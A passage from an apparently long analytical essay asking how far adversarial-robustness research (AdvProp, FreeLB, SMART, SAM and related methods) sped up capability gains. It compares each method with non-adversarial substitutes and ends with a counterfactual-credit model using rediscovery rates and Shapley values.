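min over θ of the average of [ L(θ, x, y) + max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Earlier methods had already mixed clean and adversarial images in training, but on ImageNet this had not been enough. AdvProp introduced a change to batch normalization, a standard component that rescales each internal feature by its mean and variance over the current batch of images. If a feature averages 2 on clean images and 6 on adversarial ones, its mean over an even mix is 4, which is wrong for both. AdvProp therefore gives adversarial images their own normalization layers and shares all other weights between the two kinds of image. Engineers discard the extra layers after training.

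The next table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. The attack could change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels.

| Network | Ordinary training | Both kinds of image, shared normalization | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (small) | 77.3 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 (large) | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

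Separate normalization turned the ResNets' loss of accuracy into a gain. It hardly mattered for the large EfficientNet, since shared normalization already gave 0.6 of the 0.7 points. Xie's team attributes the success of shared normalization to using a stronger network and a weaker attack than earlier studies, with a limit of 4 levels of change per pixel instead of 16. A small network needs an even weaker attack. With a limit of one level, EfficientNet-B0 reached 77.6 percent, which turned its slight loss into a slight gain.

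So the gain came from combining clean images, mild attacks, capable networks and, for most networks, separate normalization. A defender would have had little reason to look for this combination, because real attackers don't have to limit themselves to changes of one brightness level. AdvProp also made networks more robust to corruption, improving EfficientNet-B7's score on ImageNet-C from 59.4 to 52.9 (lower is better), but its stated goal was clean accuracy.

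### What could have replaced AdvProp

With a five-step attack, AdvProp takes about seven times the computation of ordinary training, because each update needs five passes through the network to construct the adversarial images, one to train on them and one for the clean images. When *Fast AdvProp* (2022) limited the original method to the computation of ordinary training, by cutting it to 15 passes through the data, its accuracy dropped sharply, to 66.8 percent. The measured gain therefore comes partly from extra computation that an engineer could have used in other ways, such as on a larger network. But moving up one size, from EfficientNet-B7 to B8, raised accuracy under ordinary training only from 84.5 to 84.8 percent, less than half of what AdvProp added to B7.

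The fairest test of a substitute is Xie and colleagues' comparison with AutoAugment on the same networks and data. The figures are again clean accuracy on ImageNet, in percent.

| Network | Basic augmentation | AutoAugment | AdvProp | Both | What AdvProp adds to AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8 | 77.3 | 77.1 | 77.1 | −0.2 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.0 | 81.7 | 81.4 | 81.8 | +0.1 |
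| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.2 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 84.3 | +0.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 84.9 | 85.2 | +0.7 |

AutoAugment, a mainstream technique from the year before, fully replaces AdvProp in the smallest network, at least at this attack strength. In the largest network it replaces little of AdvProp's gain, which is 0.9 points over basic augmentation and still 0.7 points over AutoAugment. Random noise, an older technique, would not have supplied the rest of the gain either. Xie's team notes that earlier attempts to augment ImageNet with it had failed to improve clean accuracy.

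Noisy Student, another Google technique, appeared in November 2019, the same month as AdvProp, and Quoc Le co-wrote both papers. It uses no attacks. A "teacher" network labels a collection of unlabeled photographs, and a "student" network then learns from them while dropout, random augmentation and similar noise make its task harder. Its best accuracy on ImageNet was well above AdvProp's 85.5 percent, but it used a much larger network and 300 million extra photographs, whereas AdvProp used only ImageNet. We therefore can't tell from these results which technique adds more when network size and data are equal.

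They do matter for the counterfactual gain, which depends on what the whole field could achieve. A laboratory with enough photographs and computing power could have passed 85.5 percent that month without AdvProp. Groups with only ImageNet could not have used this method, and AdvProp probably gained them close to the 0.7 points in the table.

### Language models

Adversarial training has a better record with text. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and researchers can perturb these numbers directly. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) said they were setting aside the security benefits of adversarial training to study its effect on generalization. They applied it during fine-tuning, when a model that has already learned from a large body of text trains further on a small set of examples for one task.

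FreeLB starts with a small random perturbation of the embeddings and adjusts it over several steps to raise the loss. Each step also yields a gradient for the model's weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these gradients and uses the result for a single update, so the model learns from every perturbation. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the stronger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8.

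Nobody could carry out this attack by typing, because the perturbed embeddings generally don't correspond to real words. FreeLB nevertheless owed a lot to the study of attacks. It adapts an algorithm that Tom Goldstein, one of its authors, had helped develop to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. GARD, a US military research program on defending AI against deception, partly funded FreeLB.

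Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, posted a similar method two months later. They wanted to stop large models from overfitting the small datasets used in fine-tuning. SMART has two parts. One is essentially the smoothness penalty from virtual adversarial training, applied to embeddings. The other discourages each update from changing the model's predictions too much, and involves no adversary. Jiang's team removed each part in turn and tested BERT on five language tasks:

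| Training | Average of the five scores |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.2 |
| Adversarial penalty only | 86.5 |
| Limited updates only | 86.1 |
| Both | 86.6 |

The adversarial penalty raised the average score by 2.3 points on its own, but by only about half a point when added to limited updates. The averages depend heavily on one small dataset, RTE, where the score rose from 63.5 to 71.2 with both parts and to 70.8 without the adversarial penalty. On MNLI, the largest of the five datasets, the penalty accounted for 0.8 of the 1.1 points gained. So limited updates alone could provide most of the gain where data were scarce, but much less of it where data were plentiful.

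### Was the adversarial direction necessary?

*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava et al., 2020) tested this by removing the adversary from SMART. The resulting method, R3F, adds a random vector z to the embeddings and penalizes any difference between the predictions for x and for x + z. Each update takes the equivalent of four forward passes, compared with three for ordinary fine-tuning and at least six for SMART or FreeLB.

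R3F did as well as SMART or better. Aghajanyan's team ran both methods ten times, and the median accuracy on MNLI was 91.1 percent with R3F's random noise and 90.9 percent with SMART. The comparison with FreeLB is less convincing, because it compares the best of ten R3F runs with published medians of five runs. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment, R3F's best score was 71.2 and FreeLB's median was 71.1, so FreeLB may well have been ahead. Even so, random noise achieved most of the benefit with less computation. Of the three methods, only R3F was included as a baseline in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022).

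Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) simplified the idea further in *NEFTune* by adding random noise to the embeddings without a penalty. They draw each number in the noise uniformly from between −1 and 1, then multiply it by α/√(Ld), where L is the length of the text, d is the size of each embedding and α is a setting. Before scaling, each number has a mean square of 1/3, so the noise has a typical norm of √(Ld/3). Scaling changes this to α/√3, however long the text is.

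They tested NEFTune on AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4, a stronger model, prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. For LLaMA-2 with 7 billion weights, NEFTune raised the average rate across four training datasets from 57.7 to 72.8 percent, and the rate on one of them from 29.8 to 64.7 percent. They also compared NEFTune with FreeLB on an earlier LLaMA model, with ChatGPT as the judge. Although they had tuned FreeLB's settings, it scored 63.5, compared with 62.3 for ordinary fine-tuning and 67.5 for NEFTune.

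Taken alone, the NEFTune result is weak evidence that the adversarial direction was unnecessary, because it is a single comparison on a measure that rewards style. NEFTune made answers much longer, from an average of 375 characters to 1,062 on one dataset. In a separate test, asking an ordinary model for long and comprehensive answers closed about half of the gap with NEFTune. Jain's team argues that length can't explain the whole gain, and in a small trial that they judged themselves, they preferred NEFTune's answers in 88 of 140 cases, with 22 ties. But NEFTune did not change scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, so it does not replace FreeLB's gain, which was on questions with right answers. R3F is better evidence because it was tested on the same kind of task as FreeLB.

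Random noise seems to be a good substitute for adversarial perturbations in fine-tuning language models, but a poor one in training image classifiers. Without the study of attacks, however, researchers might not have tried noise in language models. Aghajanyan's team reached R3F by simplifying SMART. Jain's team took NEFTune's scaling rule from FreeLB and related work, and Goldstein helped develop the ideas for both NEFTune and FreeLB. But input noise had been a standard remedy for overfitting since the early 1990s, so researchers could have thought of it without studying attacks. Few language researchers were looking for such a remedy, since, as Jain and his co-authors remark, the field had come to rely on better data and larger models and had neglected regularization.

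### Recent results in large models

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes adversarial training as increasingly common for large language models. But its example of adversarial training improving generalization is FreeLB, whose results come from 2019 models.

Newer experiments mostly concern random noise. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adds noise of several strengths to selected layers. Many of the noisy versions did better than fine-tuning without noise, including on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but results on two broader tests fluctuated. The gains depended on choosing the noise level and layers carefully. When many combinations are tried, some will beat the baseline by luck, so the typical gain is probably smaller than the best results suggest. Engineers also still use NEFTune.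 *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) applies it to a model with 8 billion weights that learns to pick out companies, dates and sums of money in 1,693 financial sentences, but this provides little evidence of how much the noise contributed.

Adversarial perturbations may still have an advantage when the test data differ from the training data, as *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) claims for bird recordings. None of these results shows that adversarial training improves the general performance of today's largest language models. The best-supported gains are still from 2019, on models that are now obsolete.

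### How much depended on the study of attacks

Nearly all of this work would have gone ahead without safety-motivated researchers. Its stated aims are to understand networks, reduce overfitting and raise accuracy. One small link to safety is that Jain's team acknowledges support from Open Philanthropy, which has funded a lot of AI safety research, but the US Navy and Air Force, Capital One and Amazon also funded the team. By late 2019, when FreeLB, SMART and AdvProp appeared within about two months of each other, many people with other motives were working on closely related ideas.

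Removing robustness as a goal would have prevented more of these gains. People would still have known that small perturbations fool networks, and that was enough for researchers who only wanted smoother models to develop virtual adversarial training. SMART's penalty comes from that work, so something like SMART would probably have followed. FreeLB is more doubtful, since it relied on an algorithm built to reduce the computation that defenses require. AdvProp did not need the most refined attacks, since simple gradient steps with no limit on the total distance gave EfficientNet-B7 85.3 percent accuracy, slightly more than the standard attack did. But Xie's team was responding to years of reports, mostly from people building defenses, that adversarial training damaged clean accuracy. Without that work, fewer researchers would have had the tools or the reason to try again with milder attacks.

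The gains depend most on the study of attacks if nobody would otherwise have noticed adversarial examples. Robust optimization already provided the mathematics for linear models, and hard-negative mining provided a similar idea for images, but neither gave engineers a reason to use several times as much computation to train on changes that no person could see. Until someone discovered adversarial examples, the field would probably have lacked AdvProp's gain in large image classifiers and virtual adversarial training's gains from unlabeled images. Random noise and limited updates could have produced most of the gains in language models, though perhaps later, since the researchers who showed how well noise works had started from adversarial training.

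## Did sharpness-aware minimization come from adversarial training?

The papers suggest that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) came mostly from mainstream research on generalization, although adversarial training probably made the idea easier to find. SAM resembles adversarial training, but it prepares a network for the worst small change to its weights rather than its inputs. It also improves clean accuracy much more reliably, so if it did come from the study of attacks, robustness research deserves credit for a sizeable gain in capabilities.

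### How SAM works

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced the training loss L(w) with the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights w:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ].

Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so each update approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at w.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, by ε = ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖.
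3. Compute a second gradient there, at w + ε.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary downhill step, using the second gradient.

Suppose the loss is w², the current weight is 1, and both ρ and the learning rate are 0.1. The gradient, 2w, is positive at 1, so SAM first moves uphill to 1.1. The gradient there is 2.2, and SAM applies it to the original weight, which gives 1 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.78. Plain gradient descent uses the gradient at 1, which is 2, and arrives at 0.80.

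The difference matters more when a network could settle in several valleys of the loss. For example, a narrow valley might have loss 100u² and a wide one 0.5 + u², where u is the distance from the bottom of the valley. Ordinary training favors the narrow valley because its lowest loss is 0. But within 0.1 of the bottom, the loss reaches 1 in the narrow valley and only 0.51 in the wide one, so SAM favors the wide one.

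SAM computes two gradients per update, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. The next table gives clean error on ImageNet, in percent. Ordinary training did best at 200 passes through the data, which take about as much computation as 100 passes with SAM.

| Network | Ordinary, 200 passes | SAM, 100 passes | SAM, 400 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.3 | 22.5 | 20.9 |
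| ResNet-101 | 20.9 | 20.2 | 19.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 20.3 | 19.2 | 18.4 |

With equal computation, SAM did slightly worse than ordinary training on the smallest network and about a point better on the largest. Its main advantage is that networks trained with it kept improving with longer training, while ordinarily trained networks stopped improving or got worse. SAM also adds to the gains from augmentation. A wide ResNet trained with AutoAugment had an error of 2.2 percent on CIFAR-10, and adding SAM lowered it to 1.6 percent.

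### The search for flat minima

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the idea of searching for flat minima in the 1990s, most fully in a 1997 paper. The loss changes slowly around a flat minimum and rises quickly around a sharp one. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) explains the argument that weights at a flat minimum need little precision, because small rounding errors do little harm. The network therefore takes fewer bits to describe, and simpler models tend to generalize better.

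Keskar and colleagues used the idea to explain why networks trained on large batches of examples generalized worse. Engineers wanted large batches so that many processors could share the work of computing each update. In one test on CIFAR-100, a network trained on batches of 256 images classified 63.1 percent of test images correctly, while one trained on batches of a tenth of the data classified 57.8 percent correctly. Both fitted more than 99 percent of the training images.

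To compare the two minima, Keskar's team searched a small box around each set of weights for the highest loss. The sharpness score was about 13 for small batches and 422 for large ones. SAM minimizes nearly the same quantity.

The February 2017 revision of their paper also contains SAM's objective, in an appendix on ways to avoid sharp minima. The objective is to find weights that minimize the worst loss nearby. Keskar's team took it from robust optimization but rejected it because the known method of solving it was far too slow for a neural network. They also noted that it resembled adversarial training, tried adversarial training instead, and found that it did not improve generalization. So the objective had entered the literature on flat minima more than three years before SAM, but without a fast way to approximate it.

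Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, took a different route to wide valleys, through statistical physics. They maximized what they call local entropy:

F(w) = log ∫ exp( −L(w′) − (γ/2)‖w − w′‖² ) dw′.

The integral is large when many weights w′ near w have a low loss, and γ sets how near they have to be. It is a kind of average over the neighborhood, while SAM looks for the worst point in it. The algorithm estimates this average with 5 to 20 inner steps per update, and it reached a generalization error comparable to that of competitive baselines. Foret's team cites this work and says that earlier measures of sharpness were hard to compute and differentiate.

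### From attacked inputs to attacked weights

The other possible origin is research on adversarial examples, where researchers had already gone from perturbing the input to perturbing the inside of the network. Goodfellow and colleagues tried perturbing the hidden layers in 2014 and found it worked no better than perturbing the input. *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training* (2017) perturbs the outputs of intermediate layers, with the stated aim of improving performance on ordinary test data. Perturbing the weights would have been a natural next step.

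Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, took that step in April 2020, six months before SAM. They wanted to fix a weakness of adversarial training, which is that networks learn to resist attacks on the training images much better than attacks on new ones. In their example, a network withstood attacks on 84 percent of its training images and 43 percent of the test images. Their method, AWP, perturbs the images and the weights together:

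min over w of [ max over v of the average of ( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w + v, x + δ, y) ) ],

where v is the change to the weights and δ the change to each image.

AWP improved robustness as intended, raising a standard adversarially trained network's accuracy under a demanding set of attacks on CIFAR-10 from 52.6 to 54.0 percent. When Wu and colleagues added AWP to five kinds of adversarial training, accuracy on clean images rose in three cases and fell in two. All of these networks scored between 84 and 90 percent, whereas Foret's team got 96.5 percent from a similar network with ordinary training. AWP as published was therefore not a source of capability gains, although removing its attack on the images leaves essentially SAM.

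AWP also drew on research into flat minima. Wu's team cites Keskar and *Entropy-SGD* on the link between flatness and generalization, and bases its theoretical argument on a 2017 paper whose first author, Behnam Neyshabur, later co-wrote the SAM paper. So in at least one documented case, robustness research borrowed from mainstream generalization research.

### The same idea twice in one month

In October 2020, the same month SAM appeared, Zheng, Zhang and Mao posted *Regularizing Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Perturbation*, which proposed a method with the same objective. They worked at Beihang University and the University of Ottawa, while Foret's team worked at Google. In the later version of their paper, they describe SAM as a concurrent and independent discovery of the same scheme.

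| Method | First preprint | Stated aim | Work it builds on or cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | April 2020 | Robustness to attack | Adversarial training and flat minima |
| SAM | October 2020 | Better generalization | Flat minima; cites neither AWP nor the main papers on adversarial training |
| Adversarial model perturbation (AMP) | October 2020 | Better generalization | Flat minima; cites adversarial training, and AWP as "similar" |

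We can't tell from citations in the published versions who knew what in October, because authors add references when they revise. Zheng and colleagues might have read about AWP before or after having their own idea. But their introduction is entirely about overfitting and flat minima.

SAM and AMP produced similar gains. On CIFAR-100, SAM reduced the error of a wide ResNet from 18.8 to 16.5 percent, and AMP reduced the error of the same kind of network from 19.2 to 17.3 percent. Zheng's team also compared the percentage error rates of AMP and several alternatives on a smaller network.

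| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.0 | 24.3 |
| Adversarial training on images | 5.0 | 25.2 |
| Random changes to the weights | 5.0 | 24.3 |
| mixup | 4.1 | 21.8 |
| AMP | 4.0 | 21.5 |

Random changes to the weights gave no gain here, so the adversarial direction was essential, unlike in language-model fine-tuning. Mixup achieved nearly all of AMP's gain, and on another type of network it did slightly better than AMP on CIFAR-10. So on small problems, mixup would have been a good substitute for SAM or AMP from 2017, though the field would have lost any extra gain from combining the methods.

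### Why resemblance isn't descent

The mathematical resemblance between SAM and adversarial training is very close. If SAM limits the largest change to any single weight, instead of the overall length of the change, its uphill step becomes

ε = ρ · sign(∇L(w)),

which is the fast gradient sign method with weights in place of pixels. Foret's team tried this version and found it less accurate.

SAM's formula is poor evidence of whether the method came from adversarial training. Anyone who looks for the highest loss within a small distance, and approximates the loss as linear, will get a step along the gradient. Foret's team would have reached the same formula whether they adapted it from adversarial training or derived it from an optimization textbook. Better evidence would be a citation, a recollection by someone on the team, or an arbitrary choice that two groups were unlikely to make separately.

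The two methods also protect against different things. In adversarial training, each image gets its own perturbation, while a change to the weights affects every image at once. Zheng's team shows that the solutions can differ even with a single training example. Suppose a model multiplies an input of 1 by a weight θ, and the loss equals the product when it is positive and −2 times the product when it is negative. At θ = 0, changing the input has no effect because the product stays at zero, so θ = 0 minimizes the adversarial training loss. But if the weight can change by up to 0.3, the loss at θ = 0 can rise to 0.6. The safest choice is then θ = 0.1, where the loss can't exceed 0.4.

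Experiments support the same conclusion. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes AWP's benefit mainly to less overfitting during adversarial training. Large weight perturbations made networks less robust to adversarial images, apparently because the networks used capacity to withstand changes to their weights.

Some evidence does connect SAM to the study of adversarial attacks. Foret's team calls its weight changes "adversarial perturbations" in an appendix, so they at least knew the vocabulary. They thank Justin Gilmer, who led the critique of adversarial defenses, for code they used to measure curvature. They also say the work closest to theirs is perhaps a June 2020 study of random and adversarial corruption of a network's parameters, but add that SAM "has a different basis".

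The theory behind SAM is also consistent with an influence from adversarial training. Foret and colleagues present SAM as following from a bound on the test loss. Their proof first bounds the test loss using the average training loss under random changes to the weights, then replaces this average with the worst case, which can only loosen the bound. The theory alone is at least as good a reason to train with random noise in the weights, so something else must have suggested the worst case. It may have been the success of adversarial training, but it may also have been Keskar's sharpness score, which Foret's team knew and which also uses a worst case.

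From this evidence, I think SAM got its purpose and objective from research on flat minima, and adversarial training had made it seem normal to solve such an objective with just one gradient step.

### Does flatness explain the gains?

The case that SAM came from research on flat minima rather than adversarial training is stronger if flatness helps explain SAM's success. SAM does find flatter minima. In one network, the curvature in the steepest direction was about 24 after ordinary training and 1 after SAM. Foret and colleagues also cite a comparison of 40 measures in which one based on sharpness correlated best with generalization.

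But sharpness depends partly on a network's parameterization, as Laurent Dinh and colleagues argued in 2017. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same outputs, but raising the second weight by 0.1 increases the product from 1 to 1.1 in the first network and to 2 in the second. The second network's minimum therefore looks much sharper, even though the two networks generalize equally well. AWP allows for this by scaling the perturbation to the size of each layer's weights, but the original SAM uses one radius for the whole network.

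The large-batch evidence also has a competing explanation. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) summarizes Keskar's hypothesis that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, reports that later experiments traced the poorer generalization of large-batch training to fewer weight updates, and removed the problem by adjusting the number of updates.

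Some of the results that are hardest to square with the flatness explanation come from Foret's own experiments. A more exact version of SAM's gradient gave a higher test error than the approximation. Searching for the worst weights with five steps instead of one left the error on CIFAR-10 at 2.77 percent. SAM also worked better when it found separate worst-case weights for small groups of images, although the theory concerns a single worst case for the whole training set. Smaller groups make SAM more like adversarial training, in which every image has its own perturbation. Foret's team found this effect while dividing batches among processors, so it is another similarity with no sign that they borrowed the idea from adversarial training.

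These results leave the cause of SAM's gains uncertain, but they don't change where SAM came from, because researchers can find a useful technique by following a theory that turns out to be incomplete.

### SAM in language models

Recent work on language models uses SAM somewhat differently. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests it during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. SAM did not always improve the pretraining loss, but the models lost less of what they had learned when they trained further on new tasks. In OLMo2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, a short phase of SAM reduced the damage from later training and from storing each weight in four bits. That makes sense, since both change the weights. Higher learning rates also helped, as did shortening the final phase in which the learning rate decreases, so SAM has mainstream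 substitutes here as well.

Other researchers are adapting SAM to later stages of training. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a variant on RoBERTa and on a Llama model with 3 billion weights. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies SAM to training on pairs of better and worse answers. These studies don't show that developers of the largest models use SAM. Doubling the computation for each update would be a serious obstacle in pretraining.

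### SAM under the three comparisons

SAM would almost certainly have appeared when it did even without safety-motivated researchers. Neither Foret's team nor Zheng's gives large-scale risk from AI as a reason for the work. If either paper had not been written, the other would have introduced the same objective that month. Zheng's team tested it only on small images, though, so other researchers might have been slower to adopt it from that paper alone.

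Without robustness as a goal, AWP would not exist, and the June 2020 study of corrupted parameters probably wouldn't either. SAM and AMP probably would, because their developers wanted lower test error and the literature on flat minima already contained the objective. But they might have come later, because years of work on defenses had made nested optimization problems of this kind familiar and shown how to approximate them with little computation.

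It is harder to judge what would have happened if nobody had noticed adversarial examples. Keskar's team could still have taken the objective from robust optimization, but they considered it impractical, and nobody would have seen a single gradient step work well enough on images. Someone would probably have tried the same shortcut on weights eventually, because it is a standard approximation and flatness was a popular subject. Until then, engineers would have had *Entropy-SGD*, mixup, and longer training with stronger augmentation. These could have supplied part of SAM's gain but probably not all of it, given how much SAM added to networks that already used AutoAugment.

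## How much sooner did the gains arrive, and how should the credit be divided?

Other researchers would probably have supplied most of the accuracy that masking, mixing, adversarial training and SAM provided, so the counterfactual gain depends on how much later they would have done so. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that the value of a discovery is the value of having the information sooner, not the value of the information itself. The mathematician Haggstrom (2014) quotes and defends the passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*. Bostrom is discussing winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, and argues that even a brilliant proof has probably not done the world much good if someone else would soon have solved the problem. He allows for exceptions when people use a result at once, or when important and urgent work builds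 on it.

Training techniques come closer to these exceptions than most pure mathematics does, because an engineer can try a new augmentation within days of reading about it. A commenter on Haggstrom's post gives the contrasting example of Google's first ranking method, which relied on the Perron-Frobenius theorem, a result about a century old. Mathematicians could have found the theorem fifty years later without affecting Google, but not two hundred years later. A delay matters only in the years when people would have been using the result. For anyone who regards more capable AI as a danger, the harm from finding a result sooner also counts only in those years.

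### From a rediscovery rate to an expected delay

As in Clancy's calculation, suppose that other people would find a technique at a constant rate, here r per year, so the chance that nobody has found it after t years is e^(−rt). The chance of rediscovery within one year is then 1 − e^(−r), which is 4.9 percent for r = 0.05 and 39 percent for r = 0.5. Suppose also that the technique stays useful for T years, until something better makes it obsolete. The original research makes a difference only while nobody else has found the technique, so the expected time gained is

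∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = (1 − e^(−rT))/r.

This is close to the full T years when rediscovery is very unlikely, and close to 1/r, the average wait for the next discoverer, when rediscovery is very likely.

Suppose robustness researchers publish a technique that adds 0.7 percentage points of clean accuracy and stays useful for five years. The naive credit is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 point-years, where a point-year is one extra point of accuracy for one year. With r = 0.5, the expected time gained is (1 − e^(−2.5))/0.5 = 1.84 years, so the counterfactual gain is 0.7 × 1.84 = 1.29 point-years, or 37 percent of the naive credit.

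Now suppose engineers also have a mainstream technique worth 0.5 points, and using both together is no better than using the robustness technique alone. Without the robustness research, the field would have been 0.2 points worse off until someone rediscovered the technique. The counterfactual gain falls to 0.2 × 1.84 = 0.37 point-years, or 10 percent. If the substitute appears a year late, the field is 0.7 points behind for the first year and 0.2 points behind afterwards.

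| Rediscovery rate per year | Expected time gained | Share of 3.5 point-years, no substitute | Substitute from the start | Substitute after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.84 years | 37% | 10% | 22% |
| 0.05 | 4.42 years | 88% | 25% | 39% |

In this example, the substitute matters more than the rediscovery rate, although debates about spillover usually focus on whether someone else would have had the same idea. Making rediscovery ten times as likely reduces the counterfactual gain by 59 percent, while the substitute reduces it by 71 percent at either rate. At the higher rate, the counterfactual gain doubles if the substitute takes a year to arrive.

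Using an average rate is misleading here too, because it understates the expected time gained. If r is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.5, the expected time gained is 3.13 years, the average of 4.42 and 1.84. Putting the average rate of 0.275 into the formula gives only 2.72 years.

### What the histories pin down

The histories of the techniques provide a good deal of evidence about substitutes but much less about r. The next table lists the relevant comparisons, with gains in percentage points of clean accuracy. The last column shows what the field would still have lacked if it had used the nearest substitute.

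| Technique | Wait for a close duplicate | Measured gain | Gain left after the nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout (CIFAR-10) | Days | 0.8 | 0.0 (Random Erasing) |
| mixup (ImageNet) | Weeks | 0.6 | 0.1 (Between-Class learning) |
| SAM (CIFAR-100) | Less than a month | 2.3 | 0.4 (AMP) |
| AugMix (ImageNet) | No duplicate known | 1.5 | 0.4 (AutoAugment) |
| AdvProp (ImageNet, large network) | No duplicate known | 0.9 | 0.7 (AutoAugment) |

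The first three techniques need no assumed rate, because a second team actually did the work. If one of the two teams had been absent, the field would have lost a few weeks at most, plus the small differences in the last column. These delays assume that the second team would still have existed and had a reason to do the work.

For AdvProp, the effect of the substitute, AutoAugment, is well measured, but the rate r is almost unconstrained. AdvProp's measured gain of 0.9 points comes to 4.5 point-years over five years. After subtracting what AutoAugment supplies, the counterfactual gain is 1.3 point-years if r = 0.5 and 3.1 if r = 0.05, or between 29 and 69 percent of the total. Both figures assume that the AdvProp paper was never written. If only the safety-motivated researchers had been absent, the paper would still have appeared, and the delay would be about zero.

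If nobody had noticed adversarial examples, someone would first have had to discover them and then work out how to train on them profitably. Two waits in a row, each with a rate of 0.5, give an expected delay of

(2 − e^(−rT)(2 + rT))/r = 3.26 years

within the five-year horizon, compared with 1.84 years for a single wait.

A useful life of five years may also be too long. CutMix, which improved ImageNet results about twice as much as mixup did, appeared nineteen months after mixup. In language-model fine-tuning, R3F matched or beat SMART with less computation within about a year. A shorter useful life reduces the total gain but raises the share that is counterfactual, since there is less time for rediscovery. With T = 2 and r = 0.5, the expected time gained is 1.26 years, or 63 percent of the two years.

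### When two lines would each have succeeded

So far the calculation has removed one contributor and left everything else in place, which gives a strange result in a case Haggstrom describes. Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund announced a proof of Parisi's famous conjecture on the same day as another team, Chandra Nair, Balaji Prabhakar and Mayank Sharma. Suppose that the teams worked independently, that a second proof adds nothing to the first, and that without either team the proof would have taken ten more years. Then each paper is worthless by Bostrom's standard, because the other would have arrived the same day, even though the two together brought the proof forward by ten years.

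Haggstrom says that the first assumption is almost true, the second plainly false and the third pure speculation. The puzzle doesn't depend on the details, though. It also arises with Cutout and Random Erasing, because removing only one of them would have made almost no difference, but removing both might have left the field without masking augmentations for some time.

Removing one contributor at a time can also assign too much credit in total. Haggstrom gives the example of a hot dog and a bun, each worthless to him alone but delicious together. Removing either one eliminates the meal's whole value, so together they get credit for two meals. AdvProp's gain on the ResNets would be double-counted in the same way, because it needed both adversarial images and separate normalization layers.

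The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a standard way to divide a joint result so that the shares add up to the total. Each contributor's share is the improvement it makes when it is added, averaged over every order in which the contributors could be added. In the invented example, the robustness technique adds 0.7 points alone, the mainstream technique adds 0.5 alone, and the two together add 0.7.

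| Order of arrival | Robustness line adds | Mainstream line adds |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness first | 0.7 | 0 |
| Mainstream first | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The shares add up to 0.7. The robustness line gets 0.45 points of credit, although removing it would reduce the field's gain by only 0.2, and the mainstream line gets 0.25, although removing it would not reduce the gain at all. By the same method, each of the teams that proved Parisi's conjecture gets credit for five of the ten years.

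The published accuracies for AdvProp and AutoAugment allow the same calculation with real data. On the largest network in that comparison, AdvProp alone raised accuracy by 0.9 points over basic augmentation, AutoAugment alone raised it by 0.5, and both together raised it by 1.2. AdvProp therefore added 0.7 points when AutoAugment was already in use, and AutoAugment added 0.3 when AdvProp was. Averaging each technique's two gains gives Shapley values of 0.8 points for AdvProp and 0.4 for AutoAugment. Crediting each technique only with the accuracy lost by removing it gives 0.7 and 0.3, which leaves 0.2 points unassigned. The two methods give closer results here than in the invented example because these techniques overlap much less.

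Each number answers a different question:

- The measured gain, 0.7 in the invented example, matters to an engineer who would otherwise use neither technique.
- The loss from removal, 0.2, is how much worse the field would have been without the robustness research. Somebody who is deciding whether to do or fund such research, and who worries about speeding up AI, needs this number together with the expected delay.
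- The Shapley value, 0.45, divides credit or blame for accuracy that the field already has. As an estimate of harm it would be more than twice too high.

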